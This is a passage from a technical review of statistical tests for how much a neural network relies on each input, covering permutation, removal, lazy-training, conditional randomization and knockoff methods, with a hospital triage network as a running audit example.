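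An analyst does not know B, so Horel and Giesecke estimate it by adding inputs of pure noise to the data, training the network with them, and measuring T for the noise inputs. This resembles Mandel and Barnett's use of shuffled inputs but needs only one training. Horel and Giesecke also give an alternative that avoids B, which starts by generating 500 networks with random weights. In each of 10,000 rounds, they draw a random number for every network, with a variance equal to that network's mean squared output, and record the mean squared slope of the network with the largest number. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the recorded values, after rescaling.

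They tested both versions on simulated outcomes of the form

Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos(X₄) + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1X₇ + noise

with an eighth input that had no effect. A network with 25 hidden units, trained on 100,000 cases, estimated the slopes very well. T was 1.31 for X₁, where the true value is 1.33, and 0.000004 for the useless input. Over 250 data sets, both versions always detected the seven relevant inputs. The false-positive rate was 35% with the chi-square formula and zero with the random networks.

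Horel and Giesecke call the second result perfect, but a 5% test should have produced about 12 false positives in 250 trials. The threshold was evidently too high, and the test kept its power only because the noise had a standard deviation of just 0.01, so the inputs determined the outcome almost exactly. Neither version of the threshold depends on the amount of noise, and the same threshold would probably not suit outcomes as unpredictable as illness. When they repeated the simulation with correlated inputs, the false-positive rate was 0.4%, but this was not a hard test because the useless input was still independent of all the others.

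They also applied the random-network version to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, from 1970 to 2017. Their network had 68 inputs and 150 hidden units. The previous sale price had the largest T, followed by land area and month of sale. All but four inputs were significant at the 5% level, so the sizes of T are more informative than the p-values. The month of sale takes only twelve values, which violates the assumption of continuous inputs. The triage network's scanner type, with two values, would violate it more severely.

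### Comparing networks trained with and without an input

A more direct approach is to train one network with the input and another without it, and compare their errors on new cases. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020), by Williamson, Gilbert, Simon and colleagues, gives a general theory for such comparisons. It defines importance as a property of the population:

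ψ = V(best predictor with all inputs) − V(best predictor without the tested inputs)

where V is a measure of predictive quality, such as the negative of the mean squared error. The trained networks serve only as estimates of the two best predictors.

An imperfect network can still give a good estimate of ψ because quality is almost flat near the best predictor. A network whose outputs are off by ε typically loses only about ε² in quality. The theory requires the output error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that the loss of quality becomes negligible compared with the sampling error of an average, which is of order 1/√n. The estimate of ψ is then approximately normal in large samples. With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and its square is 0.01, the same as 1/√n. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) adapts this theory to tests of many inputs,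 to limit the share of false discoveries.

The approximation fails under the null hypothesis, when ψ is exactly zero. The two best predictors are then the same function and make the same error in every case, so the difference between their errors has no sampling variation. Any difference between the trained networks comes from training.

Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, offer two solutions. Their one-split test works as follows:

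1. Divide the data into a training set and an evaluation set of m cases.
2. Train a network f on the original training records, and a network g on the same records with the tested inputs set to a constant, such as zero.
3. For each evaluation case, subtract the error of g from the error of f and add a random number with mean zero and standard deviation ρ.
4. Divide the average of these m differences by its standard error. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the result.

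Adding noise makes the test less likely to reject because of small accidents of training. Suppose the inputs are useless, but g happens to have trained slightly worse, so its average error is 0.002 higher. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, their average over 1,000 cases has a standard error of 0.0006, and the test would reject the true null hypothesis about 94% of the time. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces this to about 6%. However, the noise would also hide a real difference of 0.002, and two auditors with the same data and networks could get different p-values.

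In a simulation by Dai and colleagues, the false-positive rate without added noise was 8.3% with 2,000 cases, 10.9% with 6,000 and 19.3% with 10,000. The rate rose with more data because the natural variation shrank faster than the difference due to training. With added noise, the rate stayed between 5.3% and 6.1%.

Their two-split test avoids the noise by dividing the evaluation set in half and measuring f's error on one half and g's error on the other. Because the two halves contain different cases, there is enough variation for the normal approximation to hold.

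### The price of splitting the data

In the earlier shuffling example, comparing 200 mistakes with 230 on the same 1,000 patients gave a difference of 3 points with a standard error of 0.83. If an auditor instead tested two networks with these error rates on separate groups of 500 patients, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and the difference would no longer be detectable.

The simulations by Dai and colleagues show the same loss of power. In one, with 6,000 cases and 100 inputs, they tested two groups of only relevant inputs and one group that mixed relevant and irrelevant inputs. For the mixed group, the one-split test detected the effect 61% of the time, and the two-split test detected it 18% of the time.

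Even the one-split test loses power, because it cannot use the same cases for both training and evaluation. Fewer training cases mean worse networks, and fewer evaluation cases mean a larger standard error. The theory also limits the size of the evaluation set, since a very precise comparison would detect small differences due to training. One rule assigns only 1,664 of 100,000 records to evaluation, which makes the standard error about 5.5 times as large as it would be with 50,000. Another rule shuffles the tested inputs so that they are useless, then tries different splits and amounts of noise until the estimated false-positive rate is at most 5%. This needs two or three times as much training but usually leaves more cases for evaluation.

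Repeating the test on several random splits and combining the p-values recovers some of the lost power. Suppose five splits give p-values of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5. Reporting only the smallest would overstate the evidence. Hommel's method multiplies the smallest by 5/1, the next by 5/2, and so on up to 5/5, which gives 0.02, 0.025, 0.033, 0.25 and 0.5. It then multiplies the lowest of these by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 2.28, for a combined p-value of 0.046. For the mixed group above, combining five splits raised the power to 86%, from 61% with one split.

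Removal tests are more likely to give false positives when the network is too small than when it is too large. When the true function was a network with 64 units per layer, training networks with only 32 gave a false-positive rate of 6.7%, and combining splits increased it to 14%. Networks with 128 units gave rates below 2%, which Dai and colleagues attribute partly to early stopping. For the Wald test, a network that is too large is the greater problem.

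An auditor can also use removal tests to test a group of inputs at once. In data on 23,814 drug samples, Dai and colleagues found that details of the treatment (p = 0.014) and the survival of treated cells (p = 0.001) helped to predict how a drug works. A group of 773 gene measurements had no detectable effect (p = 0.13), perhaps because other inputs carry the same information. When they tested a network that recognises facial expressions, masking either eye alone had no detectable effect, but masking both did (p = 0.006).

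### Lazy training

Testing 20 inputs one at a time requires 21 trainings, one with all the inputs and 20 that each leave out one input. Gao and colleagues proposed a shortcut in 2022 that needs only the first of these trainings. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, July 2026) extended the shortcut to outcomes with two values, such as ill or healthy.

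The shortcut replaces the tested input with its mean and asks how the trained network's weights would adjust. For a small change Δ to the weights w, the output is approximately

f(x; w + Δ) ≈ f(x; w) + ∇f(x; w)·Δ

where ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. This expression is linear in Δ, so finding the best Δ is an ordinary logistic regression with a ridge penalty. Unlike the training of a network, it has a single solution. The method adds Δ to the weights and compares the adjusted network with the original on held-out cases. The name "lazy training" refers to the assumption that the weights barely move.

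According to Singh and colleagues, the 2022 theory guaranteed only that the approximation error was of the same order as the sampling error, but a valid test needs it to be smaller. They prove that it is smaller if the number of weights grows more slowly than √n/log n. For the 5,000 cases in their simulation, that expression equals about 8, while their network had about 3,000 weights. The condition concerns growth rates and does not set a maximum size, but the theorem hardly explains why the test worked in the simulation. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover oversized networks.

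The proof also seems to have the problem that Dai and colleagues solved by adding noise. Under the null hypothesis, the two best predictors are identical, so the variance in the theorem's normal distribution is zero. The lazy test compares both networks on the same cases and adds no noise.

The lazy test nevertheless did well in the simulations. Nine of the ten inputs were relevant, and the network had two hidden layers of 50 units. For a nonlinear outcome, the test detected each relevant input at least 96% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 4.7%. Dai and colleagues' software had a lower false-positive rate, 2.0%, but detected one relevant input only 2.4% of the time and three others less than 20% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression also missed three inputs. When the outcome depended linearly on the inputs, logistic regression and the lazy test detected all nine relevant inputs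 every time. The lazy test was four to five times as fast as Dai and colleagues' software.

The advantage over retraining is less clear. On images of handwritten eights and nines, the final lazy fit took about 4.5 seconds per region, against 11 to 25 seconds for retraining. The lazy figure excludes the 30 earlier fits used to choose the ridge penalty, which account for most of the method's running time, so the method may save no time on such a small network.

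Replacing the bottom half of each of the same images with average values raised the trained network's error by 1.050, while retraining without the bottom half raised error by only 0.075. The lazy estimate of the second increase was 0.129. Singh and colleagues treat the retraining result as the truth and call 1.050 an overestimate. But 1.050 is the relevant figure for an auditor of the trained network, because 0.075 measures how much worse a replacement trained without the bottom half would do.

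Singh and colleagues also tested 15,837 genes, one at a time, for links to cognitive decline in 521 people. None of the ten most significant genes from the lazy test were among the top ten from logistic regression. The researchers cite earlier studies that connect some genes on each list to Alzheimer's disease. This is weak support, because about 790 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, and some of those genes would probably have a plausible connection to the disease too.

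### Shrinking the network before testing it

If redundancy breaks the Wald test, one remedy is to remove it during training. In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) multiply the inputs by a matrix B before they enter the network, so the model computes g(Bx) instead of f(x). Each row of B forms one weighted combination of the inputs, and each column contains the weights of one input. For example, if B has the single row (0.6, 0.8, 0), the network receives only 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and cannot use x₃.

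Training penalises each row and each column of B as a group, which pushes unneeded ones to exactly zero. A row of zeros removes one combination, and a column of zeros removes one input. A third penalty shrinks the rest of the network.

The test for input j then resembles a Wald test of the null hypothesis that column j of the true matrix is zero. It standardises the estimated column, sums the squared entries, and compares the total with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of remaining combinations. The matrix is not unique, because the network g can compensate for changes to it, but Tan and colleagues prove that under the null hypothesis the statistic is equivalent to one computed from a standardised, unique version. They report almost perfect power for relevant inputs in simulations, with false-positive rates at the intended level.

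They also test whether a whole combination of inputs matters, using a method closer to a removal test. They split the data in half, fit the network with and without the combination on each half, and compare the fits across the halves.

The theory allows the original network to be very large, but the part left after the penalties are applied must be small relative to the data. It also assumes that every relevant input has a strong enough effect for training to select exactly the relevant inputs. In practice, the penalties may drop a weak but relevant input, which then never gets a p-value. The hidden units must also be smooth, such as the square of max(0, z), because the test relies on estimated slopes. Most existing networks have neither these units nor the matrix B, so an auditor would have to train a new network, and the result would describe that network rather than the existing one.

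The following table compares the tests when each of p inputs is tested separately. The training counts exclude repeated starts, tuning and repeated splits.

| Test | Main assumptions | Trainings | Networks for which it is credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald test | No redundant hidden units; weights close to the best ones for that size | 1 | One small hidden layer, with about as many units as relevant inputs or fewer |
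| Gradient test | Continuous inputs; smooth true function; slowly growing hidden layer | 1 | One layer of S-shaped units, with very large samples and little noise |
| Williamson and colleagues' interval | Networks approach the best predictors fast enough; importance is not zero | p + 1 | Any size that meets the required rate |
| One-split test | Networks approach the best predictors; added noise outweighs differences due to training | p + 1 | Deep networks large enough for the true function, with protection against overfitting |
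| Two-split test | As above, without added noise | p + 1 | As above, but with much more data |
| Lazy training | Weights barely move; few weights relative to cases | 1, plus p ridge regressions | Two layers of 50 units in simulations; no theory for oversized networks |
| Tan and colleagues' test of single inputs | Training selects exactly the right inputs; smooth hidden units | 2, one of them for an auxiliary network | Deep networks trained with the extra matrix, if the penalties leave only a small part |

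## When inputs are correlated

Shuffling a column gives each case a value from some other case. If the input is unrelated to the others, the altered records look like real ones, but if it is correlated with them, many do not. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy as inputs, which after shuffling has to score pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

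### Records that no patient could have

In the two-input example, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, so their values are usually close together. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45, and only about 3 real cases in 1,000 have a difference more than three times that large. After a shuffle, 34% of cases have a difference that large, so they lie where there was almost no training data.

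Training constrains a network's outputs only near the training cases. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and its outputs depend on the shape of its hidden units and on its random starting weights.

Hooker and colleagues tested the consequences on simulated data with ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise, with weights of 1 for each of the first five inputs and 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for the rest. In an earlier version of the work, *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trained a network with 20 hidden units, a random forest and a linear regression on 2,000 cases. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three models. When X₁ and X₂ alone were correlated, at 0.9, the network and the forest ranked them above X₃, X₄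 and X₅, which have the same weight, and often above X₉, whose weight is 1.2. The linear regression kept the right order, because a straight line continues the same way outside the data.

More data helped only partly. When Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of X₁ and X₂ to 0.8, strong correlation still made both inputs rank too high with 5,000 cases. They also trained 100 networks on an outcome that depended only on X₁, with X₂ as a correlated but irrelevant input. The networks' predictions were similar near the data but differed sharply away from it, which is enough to give X₂ some apparent importance.

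Later results suggest that neural networks suffer less from this than random forests. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test with fresh evaluation cases. Strong correlation raised the importance of X₁ and X₂ for the forest but changed it little for the network. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, found that the results depend heavily on the amount of training data. They trained 100 networks on samples of 200 cases, with two inputs that were almost equal and about equally influential. The average importances were about right, but in one network the square root of the importance was 0.20 for one input and 0.93 for the other, even though the networks predicted well on realistic cases. In another simulation, with 10,000 cases, shuffling gave the expected ranking for a network but not for a forest.

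All of these studies compare an input's measured importance with the importance it would have under the true relationship. Hooker and colleagues distinguish this aim from a "model audit", which takes the trained model as fixed. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2026) likewise defines extrapolation as inference about a quantity such as the average outcome, for input values outside the range of the data. A fixed network's output needs no such inference, because the auditor can compute it for any record. Shuffling therefore doesn't misrepresent the network, but it can measure the network's behaviour on combinations of inputs that no patient will have.

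Suppose a network outputs x₁, but adds 10 whenever x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1.5. If their correlation is 0.9, they differ by that much in about 8 of every 10,000 real cases. Shuffling X₂ raises this to 29% of cases, so the mean squared output change is about 29. Shuffling X₁ gives about 31. An auditor would conclude that the network relies on the two inputs about equally, although its output is x₁ in nearly every real case.

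### Three importances for the same network

Even a network that is right everywhere gets different importances from different methods. Suppose the outcome is βxⱼ plus a linear function of the other inputs and some noise, and the network has learned this function exactly. Every input has mean zero and variance 1, and xⱼ has a correlation of ρ with one other input, z. We can then split xⱼ into a part that z predicts and a remainder r:

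xⱼ = ρz + r, where r has variance 1 − ρ²

Free shuffling replaces xⱼ with an unrelated value x̃ⱼ, which changes the output by β(x̃ⱼ − xⱼ). The difference between two unrelated values with variance 1 has variance 2, so the mean squared error rises by 2β².

Conditional permutation keeps ρz and redraws only the remainder. The output changes by β times the difference between the new and old remainders, so the error rises by 2β²(1 − ρ²).

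Removing xⱼ and retraining gives a network that uses z to make up for the loss. The best substitute for xⱼ is ρz, which leaves an error of βr, so the mean squared error rises by β²(1 − ρ²).

With β = 1, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Free shuffling | Conditional permutation | Removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

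Conditional permutation gives twice the figure for removal because it fills in the part of xⱼ that the other inputs don't predict with a random draw, which is a worse guess than the average. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) halves its conditional measure, which makes it agree with the figure for removal. If several inputs are correlated with xⱼ, the share of xⱼ's variance that they jointly predict replaces ρ².

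The network's formula is the same in every row, so the last two columns can mislead anyone who reads them as a description of the network. An independent input with a weight of 0.5 has a conditional importance of 0.5, more than the 0.38 of a correlated input with a weight of 1. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that in the ten-input test, the true conditional importance of X₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. X₁ therefore also ranks below an input with half its weight, X₇.

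Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Zhu and Apley consider it as serious a problem as extrapolation. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2024) find removal-based importance hard to interpret because correlation affects it, and define a modified version to reduce the effect. Hooker and colleagues accept the reduction, and regard combining conditional redrawing of an input with retraining as "essentially the gold standard".

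Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) argue in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that the answer depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry overlapping information about its price. Someone who wants to know what each adds to the other should discount both, but someone who only wants useful predictors should not. The researchers themselves require an input to have zero importance exactly when it is conditionally independent of the outcome given the other inputs. They expect a well-trained model to rely mainly on inputs that are informative in this sense, in which case free shuffling would also meet the requirement. An auditor can't assume that a model does this, since the deployed network 0.9x₂ relies entirely on X₂, which adds no information about the outcome beyond what X₁ provides.

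### False positives after retraining

Correlation causes a different problem for Mandel and Barnett's test, which compares the network's squared slopes with those of networks trained on a shuffled column. Their simulations used 500 cases, eight inputs and a network with 30 hidden units, and they tested the one input that did not affect the outcome. Over 300 simulations, a 5% test gave false positives 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 9% when their average correlation (ignoring sign) was 0.13, and 32% when it was 0.60. An exact test would rarely exceed 8% by chance in 300 simulations, so even the mild correlation probably raised the false positive rate.

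Linear regression shows why the test rejects too often. Correlated inputs can substitute for each other, so training estimates their combined effect well but their separate effects poorly. With two inputs and a correlation of 0.9, the weight on a useless input has 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3, times the variance it would have if the inputs were independent. Shuffling the useless input removes the correlation, so its weight varies less in the retrained models, and the threshold they give is far too low. A 5% test then rejects a true null hypothesis about 39% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the chance errors in the real and shuffled fits shrink at the same rate.

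These rejections are errors about the data, since the tested input adds no information about the outcome. Many of them may still be correct about the fitted network, though this is an inference from how the test works, and Mandel and Barnett did not examine it. A rejection means that the network's slopes are steeper than those of nearly all the networks trained on a shuffled column. The slopes are a property of the network, so it does respond to the input that strongly, even if the only reason is chance in the training data.

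The network's response to x₁ could also matter once the network is deployed. Suppose the outcome is x₂ plus noise, but the trained network computes 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂. While the correlation stays at 0.9, the misplaced weight adds only 0.018 to the mean squared error. If the two inputs became independent, it would add 0.18. An auditor who dismissed the rejection as a false positive would miss this risk.

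### Drawing realistic replacements

*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* warns that shuffling can flag unimportant inputs when inputs are correlated, and develops conditional permutation for complex models such as deep networks. To get a p-value, one can use the conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2017:

1. Fit a model that predicts the tested input from the other inputs, including how much it varies around the prediction.
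2. Draw a new value of the tested input for every case from this model, and leave the other inputs and the outcome alone.
3. Measure how well a predictive model fits the real data and the redrawn data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. The p-value is (1 + number of redrawn data sets that fit at least as well as the real one)/(B + 1).

If the input is conditionally independent of the outcome, the real column is one more draw from the same distribution, so the false-positive rate is correct at any sample size, even with a poor predictive model. This guarantee requires the model in step 1 to be right.

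The original test trains a new predictive model on every redrawn data set. The holdout randomization test, which Tansey and colleagues published in 2022, trains the model once and redraws the input only in held-out cases. An auditor could use the deployed network as that model, but the result would be hard to interpret. For the network 0.9x₂, redrawing X₁ changes no output, so p is 1. Redrawing X₂ leads to rejection at most 5% of the time, because X₂ adds no information about the outcome beyond what X₁ provides. The test would usually flag neither X₁, which carries the information, nor X₂, which the network uses.

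Salem used TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, for both the predictive model and the model of the tested input. Salem ran the test five times on each of 11 synthetic data sets, with 1,000 redraws per test, and it found every relevant input in eight of them. The highest false-positive rate was the 10% mentioned earlier, on the data set with two strongly correlated inputs. That data set has four irrelevant inputs, with five repeats each, so 10% is 2 rejections in 20 tests. An exact 5% test would produce at least two rejections about a quarter of the time, so the 10% rate is weak evidence of a fault. Salem suggests that TabPFN's imperfect model of the tested input may explain the high rate.

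The test also missed the relevant input, X₁, in all five repeats on a data set where the outcome was sin(X₁) plus noise and X₂ was nearly a copy of X₁. We would expect this from the removal formula, because X₂ determines X₁ to within about 0.1, so adding X₁ can reduce the mean squared error by only about 0.01, against a noise variance of 1. Surprisingly, the test found X₁ every time on the correlated linear data set, where adding X₁ could reduce the error by just as little.

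Knockoffs avoid a separate test for each input. The analyst generates an artificial copy of every input without looking at the outcomes, in such a way that swapping any input with its copy leaves the joint distribution of the inputs and copies unchanged. A model then assigns an importance to each input and each copy. For an irrelevant input, the difference W between the two is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones are false discoveries. The analyst looks for a threshold t at which

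(1 + number of inputs with W ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with W ≥ t)

is at most the accepted share of false discoveries, and selects the inputs with W ≥ t. If 20 inputs are above the threshold and one is below −t, the estimated share is 2/20, or 10%. Because of the added 1, an analyst who accepts 10% must select at least ten inputs or none. The method therefore suits thousands of genes better than a triage network with eight inputs. It also requires a model of how all the inputs vary together, and it usually involves training a new network that takes in the copies as well.

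A simpler way to produce realistic values for a single input is to predict it from the other inputs and shuffle the prediction errors among the cases. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this can produce values outside the possible range. Their method, posted in April 2026, first converts each input to normal scores, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. It then predicts the tested input's score from the other scores, shuffles the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and converts the results to the original scale. In the ten-input test, this brought the network's importances close to the true conditional values.

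They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the scores are jointly normal. Without joint normality, the distributions can differ. Suppose two inputs are the sine and cosine of a random angle, so that every case lies on a circle. For any value of the cosine, the sine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best prediction of its score is zero. The prediction errors then equal the scores, and the method is the same as free shuffling, which moves most cases off the circle.

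*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) notes that conditional permutation has some protection against such errors, because either a good model of the tested input or a good predictive model is enough to identify irrelevant inputs. A good predictive model ignores irrelevant inputs, so the values that replace them don't affect its predictions. This protection is of little use in an audit, where the quality of the predictive model is in question.

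### Why no test of conditional independence always works

All of these methods need assumptions about how the inputs are related, and no other test could avoid this. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that for continuous variables, no test of conditional independence is both valid and powerful in general. If a test's false-positive rate is at most 5% for every distribution in which the null hypothesis is true, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, however large the sample, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

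The reason is that data for which the null hypothesis is true can look almost the same as data for which it is false. Suppose that age helps to predict an illness even when we know a patient's blood oxygen. In an almost identical dataset, the distant decimal places of the oxygen reading could encode the patient's age. The exact reading would then reveal the age, so age would add nothing and the null hypothesis would be true. There are infinitely many possible codes, and no test can rule them all out from a finite sample. A test that usually rejects the null hypothesis for the original data will therefore wrongly reject it for some coded version.

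Real oxygen meters don't encode ages, so it is reasonable to assume that small differences in a reading mean little. The theorem implies that an assumption of this kind is always necessary, and that the p-value is only as reliable as the assumption. The conditional randomization test assumes a correct model of the tested input. Another approach is to shuffle only among similar cases. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) studies doing this with bins. If the other inputs are just sex and hospital ward, the auditor can shuffle age within each combination of the two, and the theorem does not apply. Zhu and Apley point out that with many continuous inputs, the bins must be wide to contain enough cases, and shuffling within wide bins can again create unrealistic records.

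The theorem concerns what can be inferred from the data about the outcome. It makes a rejection for a fixed network no less sound, because an auditor can see directly whether an output changed.

### Moving an input in small steps

Accumulated local effects avoid both unrealistic records and the loss of importance under correlation. Instead of replacing an input's value, the auditor moves it slightly and adds up the effects:

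1. Divide the range of the input into intervals with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case, set the input to the upper and then the lower end of its interval, leave the other inputs alone, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

The resulting curve shows how the output changes as the input rises, and its variance across the cases measures the input's importance. For the network 0.9x₂, the curve for X₁ is flat and the curve for X₂ is a straight line with a slope of 0.9, so the importance of X₂ is 0.81 whatever the correlation.

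In Zhu and Apley's simulations with 200 cases, these importances varied much less between networks than those from shuffling. On the square-root scale, the standard deviation for the second input was 0.03, compared with 0.19 for shuffling. The method needs only two runs of the network per case.

Averaging within intervals can hide interactions, as with the average slopes discussed earlier. Zhu and Apley therefore developed a version that adds up the differences along many separate paths, each linking similar cases in neighbouring intervals. They applied both versions to a network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from ten inputs. The input recording whether a day is a working day had an importance of 0.09 in the averaged version and 0.56 in the path version. Rentals have pronounced rush-hour peaks on working days and none on other days, so the effect of this input depends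 on the hour and mostly cancels in the average.

The method is less useful for the triage network's scanner type because an input with two values has no small steps. The auditor must switch it completely, which may produce an unrealistic record. For continuous inputs, Borgonovo and colleagues tried an index that squares each small change without first adding the changes up, and it gave values far from the truth. With K equal intervals, the squared changes shrink in proportion to 1/K², so the index depends on how finely the analyst divides the range.

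### Checking for extrapolation

An auditor can also keep free shuffling and check whether it produces unrealistic records. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) describes such a check for random forests. Each tree in a forest sorts cases into groups called leaves and predicts each case's outcome from the training cases in its leaf. If a shuffled record lands in a leaf whose training cases are far from it, the forest is extrapolating.

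TRIP measures the average distance between each shuffled record and the training cases in its leaves. Some distance is normal even for an independent input, so Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers before training and shuffle that column as well. They then use a permutation test to check whether shuffling the real input produces larger distances than shuffling the random one.

They tried TRIP on 500 cases with eight inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values for those two were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each of the others was well above 0.5. TRIP also detected the sine and cosine pair, whose correlation is zero. When the correlation among three inputs was 0.25, most p-values were above 0.3, and shuffling inflated the importances only slightly.

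The check fails when there are many inputs, because all the distances become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases, the p-values for correlated inputs rose as the number of inputs grew from 10 to 250. Foote and Krizanc suggest combining inputs into a few groups first. A neural network has no leaves, so TRIP does not apply to it directly. An auditor could train a forest on the same data and run TRIP on that, but the result would show where the forest extrapolates, not where the network does. Measuring the distance from each shuffled record to the nearest training cases would suit the audit better, but it would have the same problem with many inputs.

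### Choosing realistic records for an audit

Conditional methods are safest when the unrealistic records will stay unrealistic. No hospital will admit the pregnant man in Hooker and colleagues' example, so it hardly matters how a network would score his record. But some combinations are rare only because of current practice, and a new policy can make them common.

The triage network is an example. Suppose half the patients have portable scans, and the other inputs identify the scanner type with 99% certainty. The network adds 20 points for a portable scan. Conditional draws change the scanner entry for only about 2% of patients, so the mean squared output change is about 8. Free shuffling changes half the entries, which gives a mean squared change of 200. If the hospital then buys portable scanners for every ward, every patient who would have had a stationary scan gets 20 extra points. The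 conditional method gives the scanner input a low score despite this effect, because its draws follow the current pattern of scanner use, which the purchase changes.

The choice of method therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Audit question | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output respond to the input in records that could occur in use? | Change the entry directly; use accumulated local effects for the size of a continuous input's effect | Someone must judge which records could occur |
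| How much accuracy would the network lose if the input's link to everything else broke? | Free shuffling | Some of the loss may come from impossible records |
| How much does accuracy depend on what only this input provides, among patients like today's? | Conditional permutation | Needs a model of the input; can nearly erase an input the network relies on |
| Does the input add information about the outcome? | Conditional randomization test, or knockoffs for many inputs | Relies on a model of the inputs; does not describe the deployed network |
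| Would training usually produce a network that uses the input? | Retrain many times and measure small or realistic changes in each network | Needs many trainings |

Reporting both the free and conditional importances can help separate the effects of extrapolation from those of ordinary correlation. In a linear network, the conditional importance equals the free importance multiplied by (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the input's variance that the other inputs predict. A gap much larger than this suggests that the network behaves strangely on unrealistic records.

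Extrapolation and correlation may each explain a gap between free and conditional importance in Borgonovo and colleagues' analysis of Boston house prices. In a regression with interactions between pairs of inputs, a zoning variable had an importance of about 220 under free shuffling, although the variance of the prices was only 84. Its conditional importance was 0.72. Correlation alone could explain the gap only if the other inputs predicted 99.7% of the zoning variable's variance, so extrapolation is the likelier cause. In their neural network, the free importance of highway access was about four times its conditional importance. Borgonovo and colleagues describe this as inflation, but a linear network that extrapolated perfectly would show the same gap if the other inputs predicted 75% of the variance in highway access.

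## Confidence intervals and what they leave out

A confidence interval for an input's importance reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. For the triage network, a single shuffle of the scanner column raised the error rate by 3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 4.6. That interval accounts for the choice of patients and the randomness of the shuffle. It would be the same whether retraining always gave an importance near 3 or anything from 0 to 10, because the calculation used only one network.

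### Sources of variation

At least five things can change an estimated importance. Which of them the interval should account for depends on whether the claim is about one deployed network or about the training procedure.

| Source of variation | One deployed network | Training procedure | How to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation cases | Yes | Yes | Resample the cases, or use the spread of their differences |
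| Random shuffles | Yes | Yes | Repeat the shuffle and average |
| Model that generates replacement values | Yes, for conditional permutation | Yes, for conditional permutation | Refit that model on resampled cases |
| Training data | No | Yes | Retrain on resampled data |
| Random start of training | No | Yes | Retrain from new random weights |

Averaging over many shuffles narrows the interval, but only up to a limit. Suppose half of the 1,000 triage patients had portable scans, so that one shuffle changes about half the scanner entries. Suppose also that switching the entry would change the network's answer from right to wrong for 100 patients and from wrong to right for 40. On average, a shuffle switches the entry for half of each group and raises the error rate by the same 3 points. After many shuffles, each of these 140 patients has an average difference of +0.5 or −0.5, and the standard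 error falls from 0.83 points to 0.58. The interval narrows to about 1.9 to 4.1 points, and narrowing it further requires more patients.

Conditional permutation adds variation because the auditor has to estimate how the inputs are related. For the network 0.9x₂, realistic replacements for x₂ change the output by a mean square of about 0.31. An auditor who estimates the relation between the two inputs from 50 cases could easily get a figure anywhere from 0.25 to 0.37, even with unlimited evaluation cases. Refitting the replacement model on bootstrap samples includes this variation in the interval without retraining the network. Refitting does not reveal that the replacement model has the wrong form, as with the sine and cosine inputs. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) leave this variation out of their intervals in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*.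 They find it hard to separate from the variation in training, since the replacement model and the predictive model may learn from the same data.

Now suppose the scanner's importance varies from one training to the next with a standard deviation of 2 points. For a patient whose score came from the deployed network, the interval from 1.9 to 4.1 is still right. A regulator who uses this one network to estimate the average importance over all trainings needs a standard error of √(0.58² + 2²), or 2.08 points, which widens the interval to −1.1 to 7.1. The regulator needs retrained networks to calculate this interval, because the standard deviation between trainings can't be estimated from one network.

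### Importance averaged over trainings

Molnar and colleagues estimate this average, the "learner" importance mentioned earlier, as follows:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a new model on the training part and measure the input's permutation importance on the test part.
3. Repeat J times and average the J importances.

If each repetition used entirely new data, the standard error of the average would be S/√J, where S is the standard deviation of the J importances. With a single data set, the repetitions share cases, so their importances are more alike than independent ones would be. This makes S too small and means averaging cancels less of the error.

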